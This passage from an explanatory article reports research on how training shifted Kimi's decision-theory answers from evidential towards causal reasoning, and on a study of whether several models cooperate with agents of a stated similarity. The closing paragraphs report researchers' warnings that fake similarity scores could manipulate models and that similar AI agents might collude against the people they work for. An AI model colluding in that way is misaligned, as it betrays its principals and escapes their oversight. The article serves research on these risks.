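| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If all 16 cooperated, the average would rise from 0.5 to 1, although the 8 defectors would each lose a little. Training instead moves the group towards the bottom row, where everyone gets nothing, because it compares a cooperator with a defector while holding the other 15 responses fixed. CDT likewise holds the prediction fixed when it compares one box with two.

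Several commenters thought that a training method that lowers the average score must be broken. Others replied that standard methods are supposed to work this way, because they improve a model's results against opponents whose behaviour stays the same. A company that wanted its copies to cooperate could give both members of each pair their combined score. With the payoffs above, two cooperators total 2, a cooperator and a defector total 1, and two defectors total 0, so a copy would score higher by cooperating, whatever its partner did.

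### What changed in Kimi's answers

Training lasted 70 steps. In the researchers' published examples from the stallholder prompt, Kimi holds its price at steps 1 and 35 on the grounds that its twin will reason the same way. By step 70 it slashes the price, arguing that this is better whatever the other stallholder does.

Its stated views also changed. When asked for its favourite decision theory, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and only 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32 percent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The change extended well beyond questions about copies of Kimi, since 7 of the 24 answers were about predictors and only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies.

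Only 3 of those 24 answers were to abstract questions, as were both answers that moved the other way. DTBench alone therefore provides almost no evidence that Kimi's position on the theory changed, as opposed to its answers about particular cases. The evidence for a change on the theory comes mainly from the question about its favourite theory.

Training changed what Kimi tends to say but didn't give it a stable view, because its answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. Afterwards, it agreed in 18 of 20 trials. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that problem, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to argue for cooperating again.

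The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models directly on twin prisoner's dilemmas. More realistic training with several agents would probably push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, but there could be far more of it. Later training might also easily reverse the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

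There is some evidence that ordinary training has had only a small effect in pushing models towards CDT so far. If the effect were strong, the most capable models should favour CDT, but they favour EDT or FDT. One of DTBench's developers takes this as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much relevant training. Another commenter expects commercial pressure to help, because companies want their own agents to work together.

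### Copies that choose at random

Copies of a language model share only their probabilities, so if Kimi cooperates 60 percent of the time, one copy may cooperate while the other defects. The training therefore doesn't teach Kimi to reject an obviously correct answer, though it would if the copies were identical programs that never chose at random.

How much an evidentialist model can learn about its twin from its own choice therefore depends on how well it knows itself. Suppose it has no idea how often it cooperates and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, it should think its twin will cooperate with probability 2/3. If it defects, it should put this at 1/3. EDT then gives:

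Cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

Defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

So under EDT this model should defect. With these payoffs, EDT favours cooperating only if the twin is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the model cooperates than when it defects. A model that had measured its own behaviour exactly would learn nothing about its twin from its own choice, so it should also defect.

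You get a different answer if you choose a policy for every copy in the same position, as FDT's defenders recommend. Two copies that each cooperate with probability c average c points, so both should always cooperate. The researchers point out that a model that did this would be immune to their training, because there would be no defections to reinforce.

That protection depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 2, the best shared policy would be to cooperate only 75 percent of the time, and training could reinforce the remaining defections. In half of Kimi's prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points. The best shared policy there is to cooperate about 56 percent of the time, which averages 2.5 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Some defection in those prompts was therefore sensible even for a model that reasons well about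 its copies, though always defecting still earns nothing.

The researchers also suggest telling the model, during training only, to reason according to CDT. The model might then connect its defections with the instruction and stop defecting once the instruction is removed. They warn that this could backfire by producing more causal reasoning for the training to reinforce.

### Telling models how similar they are

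Most agents a model deals with will be somewhat similar to it but not exact copies. Kundu and colleagues told nine models that they were playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a stated similarity to themselves, from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten responses at each level.

When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity, cooperated more as the figure rose, and always cooperated once it reached some point between 60 and 80 percent. Kimi K2.6, without the special training, was one of the six. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent, often reasoning like a causal theorist that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent, in seven out of ten responses, but cooperated less above that and always defected at 100 percent.

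The models that cooperated seem to have done so mostly for their own benefit. Their written reasoning often included the argument that similar agents will choose alike, and seldom mentioned the other agent's welfare. Many treated the similarity figure as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues developed a mathematical account of this reasoning, under which players in their version of the game should cooperate if similarity is above 50 percent. By that standard, the six models were slightly too reluctant to cooperate.

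The models weren't cautious enough about where the similarity score came from. In some trials, the researchers said it measured how closely the two agents' random coin tosses or die rolls had matched, which doesn't help predict how either will play. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that such a score was meaningless. Even so, when it reached 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. In the main experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the researchers said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

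A match between two sets of coin tosses gives neither an evidentialist nor a follower of FDT a reason to cooperate. A model that cooperates because of such a match may have learned that similar agents should cooperate without learning why. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use made-up similarity scores to manipulate such models, and that agents that really are similar might collude against the people they work for.
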